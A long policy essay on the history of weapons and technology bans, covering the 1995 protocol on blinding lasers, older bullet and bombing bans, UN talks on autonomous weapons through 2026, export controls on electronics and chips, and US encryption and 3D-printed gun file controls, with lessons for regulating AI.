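Sweden raised the issue of laser weapons in the 1970s, when American companies were starting to develop them. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states objected and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991.

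Opponents of a ban said that blinding a soldier was better than killing him. Peters replies that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days, but blinded soldiers never return.

By 1995 several weapons were well past the planning stage.

| Weapon | Developer | Position in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
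| ZM-87, on a tripod | Norinco, China | Advertised at an arms fair |
| Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), on a rifle | Lockheed Sanders, United States | About to enter production |
| Stingray, on a vehicle | Martin Marietta, United States | Prototypes |
| Dazer, portable | Allied-Signal, United States | Prototype |
| Cobra, portable | McDonnell-Douglas, United States | Prototype |

Norinco promised in a sales leaflet that its laser would "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The LCMS could blind someone permanently from up to a kilometre away, although its official purpose was to find and jam optical equipment. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that the American military had sent Stingray and Dazer to the 1991 Gulf War but had not used them.

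Supporters of a ban took it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The members had called a review conference for the autumn of 1995 mainly to discuss landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to get lasers considered. At a preparatory meeting that January, the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on lasers. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

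The American position changed within eight months. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary, William Perry, in July. Perry found that few senior officers thought blinding useful or appropriate. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for the LCMS. The next day Perry's department renounced lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS on 5 October, and the conference adopted Protocol IV eight days later.

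Doswald-Beck thinks the weapons on the market helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the danger as a distant one.

### What Protocol IV forbids

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has four short articles.

Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It also forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone, whether a state or not.

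**Article 2** covers all military lasers. Armed forces must take every feasible precaution against blinding people permanently, including training their troops.

**Article 3** exempts blinding that is an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling loss of sight that cannot be reversed or corrected. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes, so a soldier who loses one eye but sees well with the other does not count as blind.

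The Protocol does not ban research, production or possession of blinding laser weapons, and it provides for no inspections. It also does not cover lasers that only dazzle people temporarily.

The ICRC had proposed a broader rule against blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain resisted, fearing that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. Germany answered that they should worry more about their own soldiers being blinded. The final text closely followed the wording of Perry's September policy.

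Peters particularly objects to the exemption for lasers aimed at optical equipment. A beam aimed at a pair of binoculars reaches the eye behind them before it damages the glass, so she does not accept that the injury is incidental. In November 1995, an American army lawyer suggested that the ban was narrower still and that the Protocol forbade only mass blinding. Perry rejected that reading the following May, but the episode shows how much such a ban depends on the good faith of those applying it.

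### How well the ban has held

The Protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. In a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called blinding lasers the first weapon to be outlawed before reaching the battlefield since exploding bullets in 1868.

Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) credits the Protocol with halting American and Chinese development, and finds no use of the weapons in any conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) adds that even states outside the Protocol have neither produced nor used them. The claim about production is too strong, because there were American prototypes and a Chinese weapon was on sale in 1995. Both organisations also campaign for similar bans, so they have an interest in presenting this one as a success. Still, the claim about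 use is easier to believe than any claim about what armies keep in storage, because an army that blinded soldiers in large numbers would have had trouble hiding it.

Individual injuries are harder to judge. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the Gulf War who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly lost his sight. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding weapon. But an ordinary Iraqi rangefinder could have caused a similar injury, and under the later Protocol, whether anyone had broken the law would depend on which device was used.

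Governments still argue about what a laser was used for. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a military-grade laser. China replied that its crew had been measuring the other ship's distance and speed. Protocol IV would not have settled the dispute even if the Philippine account was right, because it bans only laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the sailors' blindness was temporary.

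### Why armies gave the weapon up

Low military value is the most common explanation for the ban, and there is good evidence for it. A laser weapon needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. A soldier may not know whether his laser has hit someone, though he can usually see whether a rifle shot has. American forces already had long-range guided weapons that did more. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding.

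But people inside the programmes had thought otherwise. American military studies described laser weapons as "highly effective force multipliers". One estimate put US spending on them at more than $400 million by 1995, and the army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS units. The weapon looked much less valuable once the Defense Secretary asked his senior officers whether they wanted it. So the countries that joined the ban did give up something, but no army had come to depend on it.

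Armies also kept nearly all other uses of lasers. They could still use them to find and mark targets, attack sensors and dazzle opponents, and they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. The Protocol allowed these uses because it defined the banned weapons by their purpose. Without that definition, the United States would almost certainly have blocked the Protocol, so American consent depended partly on the loopholes that Peters criticises.

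Revulsion at blinding helped bring about the ban, but it was not enough on its own. A Swedish and Swiss proposal failed in 1986, although blinding was as horrible then as in 1995, when the ban was adopted. American army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy with a laser did not cause "unnecessary suffering", the legal test for an inhumane weapon. In 1994 the ICRC made the injury easier to imagine with a brochure that showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign, which gave politicians a reason to question laser programmes that few of them had noticed.

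Rich countries also had a selfish reason to agree. The ICRC expected a mass-produced blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Armies with advanced lasers would have kept their advantage for a few decades at most, after which their own soldiers would have faced the same weapon from poorer states and terrorists.

### Explosive bullets and bombs from balloons

States have rarely banned a weapon before using it widely. Two older attempts help test these explanations, because one largely succeeded and the other failed.

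By 1867 armies had bullets that exploded inside a human body. The Russian government offered to renounce them if others did, and in 1868 nineteen states signed the St Petersburg Declaration against explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The bullets had some military use. Britain made sure the ban applied only between the signatories, which left it free to use them in colonial wars. Britain later made "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded in the body instead of exploding. Other states banned those in 1899, arguing partly from the earlier declaration, and Britain accepted the rule by 1907.

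By contrast, a ban on bombing from the air did not last. At the Hague conference of 1899, when balloons were too inaccurate to be much use for bombing, states agreed not to drop explosives from them for five years. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed a renewal. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now wanted to extend it because aircraft threatened its naval supremacy. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and within a few years all the main powers in the First World War were bombing cities. An American proposal of the early 1930s to abolish bombers also failed, partly because governments feared that anyone could convert civilian aircraft into bombers.

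Military value appears to explain most of the difference between the outcomes. Explosive bullets were useful but replaceable, while states expected an advantage from bombers that they would not give up. The ban on bombing failed even though many people found the practice abhorrent. Britain's change of mind complicates the pattern, since a state may support a ban because it expects a weapon to work well for its rivals.

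A more hopeful reading of the bombing case is that the failed rules gave later lawyers and diplomats something to build on. In 1977 states agreed on formal limits to attacks from the air, but this was more than three decades after the bombing of the Second World War, so the case is weak encouragement for anyone who needs a ban to work soon.

### Laser pointers and aircraft

Protocol IV was written for armies, but civilians have misused lasers far more often, mainly by shining pointers at aircraft. The light spreads across the cockpit window and can dazzle a pilot during landing, though it rarely causes lasting injury.

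The United States has tried both limiting which laser pointers can be sold and punishing people who misuse them. Federal rules cap the pointers' power at 5 milliwatts, but when NIST tested 122 pointers in 2013, about 90 per cent of the green ones and 44 per cent of the red ones failed to meet federal safety rules. In 2012 Congress made aiming a laser at an aircraft a specific federal crime, with up to five years in prison. Pilots reported about 3,500 laser strikes to the Federal Aviation Administration that year, 13,304 in 2023 and 12,840 in 2024.

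Better reporting may explain part of the rise, and nobody knows how many strikes there would have been without the law, but neither measure has come close to ending the practice. Pointers are cheap and easy to buy online, and the police have to find one person holding a small device in the dark. An army that wants blinding weapons needs a budget, a supplier and trained troops, which outsiders are more likely to notice.

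### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Campaigners cite Protocol IV as a model for banning autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch argues that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons both offend public conscience, could spread quickly and have doubtful standing under existing law. It adds that the laser ban left useful technology alone. Armies still guide weapons with lasers and surgeons still correct eyesight with them, so a ban on autonomous weapons need not hold back self-driving cars.

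The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the laser ban is a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. In her account, bans are more likely to succeed when a weapon is of limited use, armies have other ways to do its job, and they have not yet made it part of their forces. Narrow, clear bans are also more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers met these conditions fairly well. Autonomous weapons are useful, include a huge range of machines and, by Crootof's definition, were already in service.

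Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers were one type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. It concludes that the greater danger makes a ban more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but it does not make one more likely, because armies want these weapons for the same qualities that make them dangerous.

A better reply for campaigners is that a ban looked unlikely in January 1995, when a superpower opposed any protocol and a blinding laser was nearing production. These weapons now look easy to give up partly because states gave them up. But this history shows only that opposition can collapse when demand for a weapon turns out to be weak, and interest in autonomous weapons has grown while states have been discussing them.

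The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) proposes a narrower ban, on systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, with rules for other autonomous functions. It praises Protocol IV for drawing an early, clear line, and criticises the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons because it covers only weapons "primarily designed" to burn. The two protocols differ less than the article suggests, because Protocol IV also depends on what a weapon is designed to do, although its wording is tighter because blinding need only be one of the weapon's functions. Demand probably explains their different results better than wording does, since armies wanted fire-starting munitions much more than blinding lasers.

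### A ban by purpose for AI

A similar rule for AI would forbid people to build, sell or use a system for a named harm, such as designing nerve agents, without restricting chips or other models. It would place little burden on honest developers. It could also stop companies from selling banned systems openly, because they would find it hard to advertise them or win government contracts for them. Enforcing the rule would require evidence like Norinco's leaflet and the LCMS contract.

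The rule would work badly for general-purpose models. If one helped a poisoner, its developer could truthfully say that nobody had designed it for that. Lawmakers could also copy Article 2 and require every developer to take feasible precautions against the forbidden use. They would then have to decide which precautions count as feasible, which is harder than telling soldiers not to point a rangefinder at people's eyes.

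A model's purpose can also change after release, because other people can retrain an open-weight model for a banned use. Many of them would be more like people with laser pointers than like armies, since they would need no large budget and leave few contracts as evidence. Serious harm that nobody intended involves no forbidden purpose, so a rule against it has to apply to what an AI system can do or to the resources used to make it.

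## Autonomous weapons built from commercial parts

The resources behind an AI system are harder to control when they are on general sale, as they are for autonomous weapons. The blinding lasers of 1995 were specialised products from a few arms companies, but a drone that finds and attacks its own target can use the same kinds of camera and computer as a delivery robot.

### What makes a drone autonomous

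An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio and decides what to hit. In an autonomous drone, a small onboard computer does this work. It receives images from a sensor, usually a camera, and runs software trained to recognise, for example, a truck. The software's output guides the drone's flight.

Each of these parts has a large civilian market. Phone makers buy camera sensors by the billion, and makers of factory robots and security cameras buy small computers that can run image-recognition software. Similar software counts cars at a junction or finds weeds in a field. Surveyors use drones that fly a route unaided, and some camera drones follow a moving person. The explosive charge is the main part that electronics shops don't sell.

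The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that autonomous weapons are defined by what they do rather than how they look, and that some don't use AI at all. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Those guns protect one ship against objects that are plainly missiles, but someone who sends an autonomous drone over a town may not know what, when or where it will strike.

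### Autonomy in Ukraine and other wars

In Ukraine, autonomy mostly covers the end of a drone's flight. A pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects it on a screen, and then software takes over. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts this last stretch at 500 metres. Both armies jam radio signals, so pilots often lose contact with a drone just before it arrives, but onboard software can guide it without the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Even half that gain would give armies a strong reason to use it.

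The equipment is cheap by military standards. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit. The small drones that carry such kits often cost a few hundred dollars.

Reports conflict on whether any weapon has chosen its own victims. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones "to deadly effect". But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons, and KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) says that humans remain in control for now, if very remotely. Some of this disagreement may be about definitions, since one observer might call a drone autonomous because nobody steers it at the end of its flight,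 while another might say a human controls it because a pilot chose the target. The facts are also hard to establish because videos and wreckage don't usually show whether anyone approved a strike.

Figures from other wars rarely count autonomous drones separately. According to a UN report, drones caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties it counted in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, but the percentage also includes drones that people flew by hand.

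Armies also use AI that isn't built into weapons. According to Mother Jones, the Israeli military used it to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and the Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, in the war against Iran. A person can still reject such a system's proposals, but checking each one properly is difficult when there are hundreds of thousands.

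### Export controls on ordinary electronics

The war in Ukraine has tested whether governments can keep commercial parts out of an enemy's weapons. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation, studied 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component. Most came from American companies. Some were already under export control, but many were ordinary chips with civilian uses. Few of the weapons were autonomous, but autonomous drones need similar parts.

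The United States, the European Union and their allies widened their export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The next year they agreed on a common list of the goods that Russian arms makers most needed. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of these goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their pre-invasion level. Many arrived through companies in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

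That 10 per cent probably understates the effect of the controls, because it measures spending, and higher prices meant that Russian buyers got fewer parts for the same money. In December 2023 the United States also threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and some banks then delayed or refused those payments. The controls made Russian weapons more expensive to build but did not stop production.

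Ordinary chips are difficult to control because they are cheap and numerous. One may cost a few dollars and pass through several distributors without its manufacturer ever dealing with the final buyer. Advanced AI chips are far fewer and far more expensive, so Russia's success in buying ordinary electronics is weak evidence about whether controls on AI chips can work.

### The talks from 2013 to 2026

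Campaigners began asking for a treaty before these weapons were common. Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has called for binding rules since 2013. That year the members of the CCW, the treaty that already covered blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and talks began in Geneva in 2014.

By the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most members wanted curbs on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia opposed them, and the meeting ended with only a vague statement about considering possible measures, The Seattle Times reported in *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the majority could not adopt curbs there.

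Supporters also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority but can't bind states. The vote counts in Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*, Human Rights Watch and The Times of Israel show large majorities each time.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Purpose of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | To collect states' views in a report |
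| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | To hold a meeting in New York |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | To call for negotiations on rules |

Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution. The United States and Israel joined them in opposing the 2026 text. Neither of the two governments that joined had necessarily changed its mind, because the earlier resolution arranged a discussion and the later one called for negotiations.

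A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a list of elements for a possible agreement, and adopted it by consensus in September 2026. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply to them, and require enough control and human judgement to comply with those laws. They also cover ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

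The definition depends on what a weapon can do. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on its last day that members had rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. Under this wording, unlike that of the ban on blinding lasers, a government can't exempt a drone by saying it designed it for another job.

He also distinguished between weapons that soldiers send against a particular enemy formation and weapons that are given a class of targets, such as tanks, and select among them. The definition covers the second kind. By that test, a drone whose pilot has chosen one truck is probably not an autonomous weapon, even if software flies the last 500 metres. Much of the autonomy now in use in Ukraine would then fall outside the rules.

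Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the consensus text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, or whether a system is predictable, reliable and explainable. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

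The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told AFP that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority".

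Delegates reached a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and will then recommend which it should be. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding agreement was still possible. Rain Liivoja, a legal expert quoted in The Standard's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, thought there would probably be no treaty by the end of 2028.

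### The arguments for and against a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and to restrict the rest. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong however good the technology gets. She also raised the practical problem that a machine, unlike a commander, can't be held responsible for breaking the laws of war. Austria adds that without a common rule, each country will interpret the existing law in its own way.

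The United States says that existing law is enough. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, which states could adopt and update more quickly than a treaty as the technology changed. A treaty would also create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. In the same paper, the United States said that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate or to cause excessive injury, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

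Russia likewise sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that human control matters but each state should decide what form it takes, according to a transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Israel has long argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. All three countries make such weapons or their components, so they would have something to lose from new restrictions.

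Other governments are in between. China abstained in October and says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are right, which commits it to very little. India wants more discussion and does not want the technology stigmatised. Turkey joined the September consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

The American claim about precision may be correct for some weapons, because a guided drone that hits the right truck endangers bystanders less than an artillery barrage. But nobody can yet test the claim properly in war, because outsiders can't tell which strikes were autonomous. The same lack of evidence weakens the argument that no one has shown these weapons to be indiscriminate.

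### When arms control works

Whether the instrument is legally binding may matter less than either side suggests. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts since antiquity to restrict weapons and found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept some informal understandings.

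Scharre and Lamberth explain success by two things, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible states think it is, whether because it causes cruel injuries, can't spare civilians or threatens stability. Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden;
- armies that can keep to the line in a real war;
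- some way for states to see whether others are complying;
- a small number of states whose agreement is needed.

Military value counts most, but it doesn't decide every case. Chemical weapons would still be useful, if only because they force an enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most states have given them up. Fear of retaliation is part of the reason. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond with gas of its own.

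Simple bans have also lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and bombing collapsed in wartime. This is a bad sign for the present talks, which aim to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A complete ban would be simpler, but it has little chance because too many armies want the weapons.

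One success in the study did work through control of production. In 1607 Japan's new rulers ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city and required government approval for every gun. They later paid the gunsmiths salaries whether or not they made anything. For most of the next 250 years the country produced only a few hundred guns a year, and it had no effective defence when an American naval squadron arrived in 1853. The policy depended on a single government that ruled all the makers and had just ended a long civil war. No government rules all the makers of small drones.

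Autonomous weapons do badly on most of the conditions. Their military value is high and rising. The experts' definition gives states a clearer line than before, but states still disagree about how much human control is enough. Many countries and some armed groups can build the weapons, and armed groups don't sign treaties.

Verification is perhaps the worst problem, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could examine the software if a state let them, but the state could cheat by installing a different version after they left. Cheating on a missile treaty, by contrast, would require building more missiles.

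Scharre and Lamberth suggest ways round this. States could restrict what outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not only the nuclear-armed ones. A drone ban was more realistic in 2022 than it is now, because armies have since come to rely on small armed drones of every sort. States could also agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, which crews could observe. This looks more achievable, though it would not protect people on the ground in Ukraine or Sudan.

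### A small model on a cheap chip

The last option Scharre and Lamberth consider is restricting the chips. Their conditions are that governments must be able to control the chips and that the chips must be essential to the forbidden capability. Neither condition holds for a drone that recognises trucks.

Recognising objects in pictures is a much narrower task than writing or answering questions. A model that does it can have a few million weights, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more. Researchers have published many such models already trained on everyday photographs, and an engineer can use a single computer to adapt one to new pictures. The adapted model runs on a chip that costs tens to hundreds of dollars. A rule for large training runs would not apply to this work, and a ban on selling advanced chips would barely slow it.

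Unlike uranium or cloning, autonomous weapons are partly AI themselves, so they are direct evidence that controls on large clusters of chips can't prevent some dangerous uses of AI. They don't show how many other dangerous uses such controls would miss. Planning a cyberattack or helping design a virus would require much broader abilities than a drone's camera software has, and today those abilities generally come from models that took enormous amounts of computing power to train.

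Only some military AI depends on advanced chips. Tools built on large language models, like those the Pentagon uses, normally run in data centres, and a government without advanced chips would find it harder to build such tools. Controls on these chips could slow a rival's planning and intelligence work without affecting its drones.

### Production, training and logistics

A weapon built from cheap parts isn't necessarily effective. RUSI reported in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. Many of those that arrived failed to destroy what they hit. Better guidance should help, but crews must still find targets, plan routes, handle explosives and keep up with changes in enemy jamming. The software also needs updating, because an enemy can disguise its vehicles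 or build cages over them.

An army also needs drones in quantities that no amateur could produce. Ukraine made about two million in 2024, according to its government, and needed hundreds of companies and a steady supply of motors, batteries and explosives to do it. China supplies many of the world's small motors and batteries, and has restricted exports of some drones and parts since 2023. It may therefore be possible to control mass production through hardware to some extent, but China is better placed to do so than the countries asking for a treaty.

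These obstacles matter much less to someone planning a single attack. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons, whereas nuclear weapons are out of their reach. A group that needs only one drone to reach its target can accept a failure rate that an army could not, and it can buy the parts in quantities too small for customs officers to notice. The hardest item to buy would be the explosive, which most countries already control.

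## Encryption software and 3D-printed guns

Someone who wants an armed drone has to buy parts, but strong encryption requires only a program, which is a file. Encryption scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until about 2000 the United States tried to keep strong encryption programs from leaving the country. Since 2013 it has had a similar problem with design files for 3D-printed guns. In both cases officials struggled to contain the files and turned to physical objects instead.

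### Encryption on the munitions list

Before the 1970s, few besides governments used encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. The State Department therefore kept encryption equipment on its list of munitions, alongside tanks and missiles.

Then academics with government research grants invented public-key cryptography. Older systems required two people to share a secret key before they could communicate. In the new system, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and a private key, which they keep secret and use to unscramble it. Two strangers can therefore communicate privately, as a customer and an online shop need to do.

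Vermeer recounts that the NSA tried and failed to end the funding for this research. Someone at the agency also warned an engineering society that its symposium on cryptography would break the arms export rules, and the press accused the NSA of harassing scientists. The agency had more success for a while from 1979, when it began discussing its concerns openly with academics, who accepted that some research needed a security review and helped set limits on it.

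Software companies had much more to lose from the controls than academics did. They needed approval to export an encryption product, and reviewers turned down strong products unless they had key escrow, which keeps a spare key for the authorities. Strength depended largely on the length of the key in bits, as each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. In the early 1990s the usual limit for mass-market software was 40 bits, or about a trillion possible keys. That was too few by 1995, when a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly on about 120 workstations.

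### PGP and the printed book

Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported munitions without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but the government could not have recalled the copies already abroad.

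The rules also treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that a disk of the same programs needed a licence. PGP's supporters therefore printed its source code, the form of a program that people can read, as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program legally.

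Other opponents argued in court that the rules violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution by restricting free speech. Campaigners later summed up the results as "code is speech". In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a federal appeals court ruling on printed guns, Krause (2026) reviewed the main decisions and found them more complicated than that slogan suggests.

In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals court held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to explain and test their ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger* (2000), another court compared source code to a musical score and held that the First Amendment protected it. But the court said the government could still restrict code because of what it does, as long as the restriction passed a moderately demanding test, and it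 left a lower court to decide whether the export rules passed. In *Corley* (2001), a third court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the software did. The litigation made the export rules harder to defend, but none of the three decisions permanently struck them down.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to govern encryption through hardware. The Clipper chip, designed by the NSA, would scramble telephone calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than the encryption in most exported software. Each chip also had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a call could collect both halves and listen. Nobody had to buy a phone with the chip, but the government planned to buy some and hoped that other buyers would do the same.

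To find the right key, the police needed a short block of data that each phone sent to identify its chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace this block with a false one that the other phone would accept, giving both people strong encryption that the police could not unlock.

Engineers could probably have fixed that flaw, but the chip would still have lacked customers. PGP encrypted messages on an ordinary computer without giving any agency a copy of the key, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone that the US government could listen to. Banning every alternative might have created a market for the chip, but the government would then have been trying to control software again. Few people bought Clipper phones, and by 1996 the plan was effectively dead.

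### The cost of weak encryption

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a two-year study for Congress, recommended that the government promote the wide use of encryption. Its chapter on export controls describes a conflict between the NSA's need to intercept messages and legitimate businesses' need to protect theirs. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the study found that the controls were damaging the American computer industry and recommended relaxing them as quickly as possible.

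Drawing on the study, Vermeer concludes that the controls caused American software companies to lose market share to firms in countries without similar rules. The controls also slowed the use of encryption inside the United States, although they did not apply there, and this left Americans less secure. One likely reason is that companies could save money by selling the weak export version everywhere instead of making a stronger one for the United States.

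The controls had some of the effect the NSA wanted. Vermeer judges that they very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, though motivated users could still get it. Most people use whatever comes with their software, so weakening the standard product exposes many messages. The controls did least to stop people such as spies and drug traffickers, who had a reason to look for something better and may have been the NSA's main concern.

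As banking and shopping moved onto the internet, more companies needed encryption that worked across borders. At the end of 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to milder controls under the Commerce Department. In January 2000 it let companies sell products with keys of any length to most countries, usually after a single review. Some restrictions remained, including on sales to countries under American embargo.

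Engineers had built a weak "export-grade" encryption option into internet standards so that American and foreign computers could communicate, and many systems kept it long after the rules requiring it had ended. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker positioned between a browser and a website could trick them into using this option, break the short key and read the traffic. Vermeer adds that weakening encryption for export was also implicated in flaws revealed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services.

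### A pistol as a download

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, published design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the organisation to take the files down while officials decided whether publishing them had required an export licence. The department relied on the arms regulations that had once covered PGP. Defense Distributed complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

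Defense Distributed sued the federal government in 2015. Three years later the government settled and agreed to let the company publish its gun files, but several states persuaded a judge in Seattle to block the arrangement. New Jersey's attorney general also threatened legal action. The company removed the files from its website again and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards for the next few months. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

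According to Krause, the company resumed publishing online in 2020. It now screens visitors and refuses to supply people outside the United States or people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The state therefore changed the behaviour of a company with a name, an address and lawyers. It has much less influence over an anonymous person who already has the files and passes them on.

Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, also challenged New Jersey's law as a limit on speech, and lost in February 2026. Krause wrote that the First Amendment covers code only when the use at issue involves expressing or communicating ideas, so it doesn't cover purely functional code. An act isn't speech just because it can teach people something, as robbing a bank may teach bank robbery. Courts must therefore ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, who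 is communicating with whom and for what purpose.

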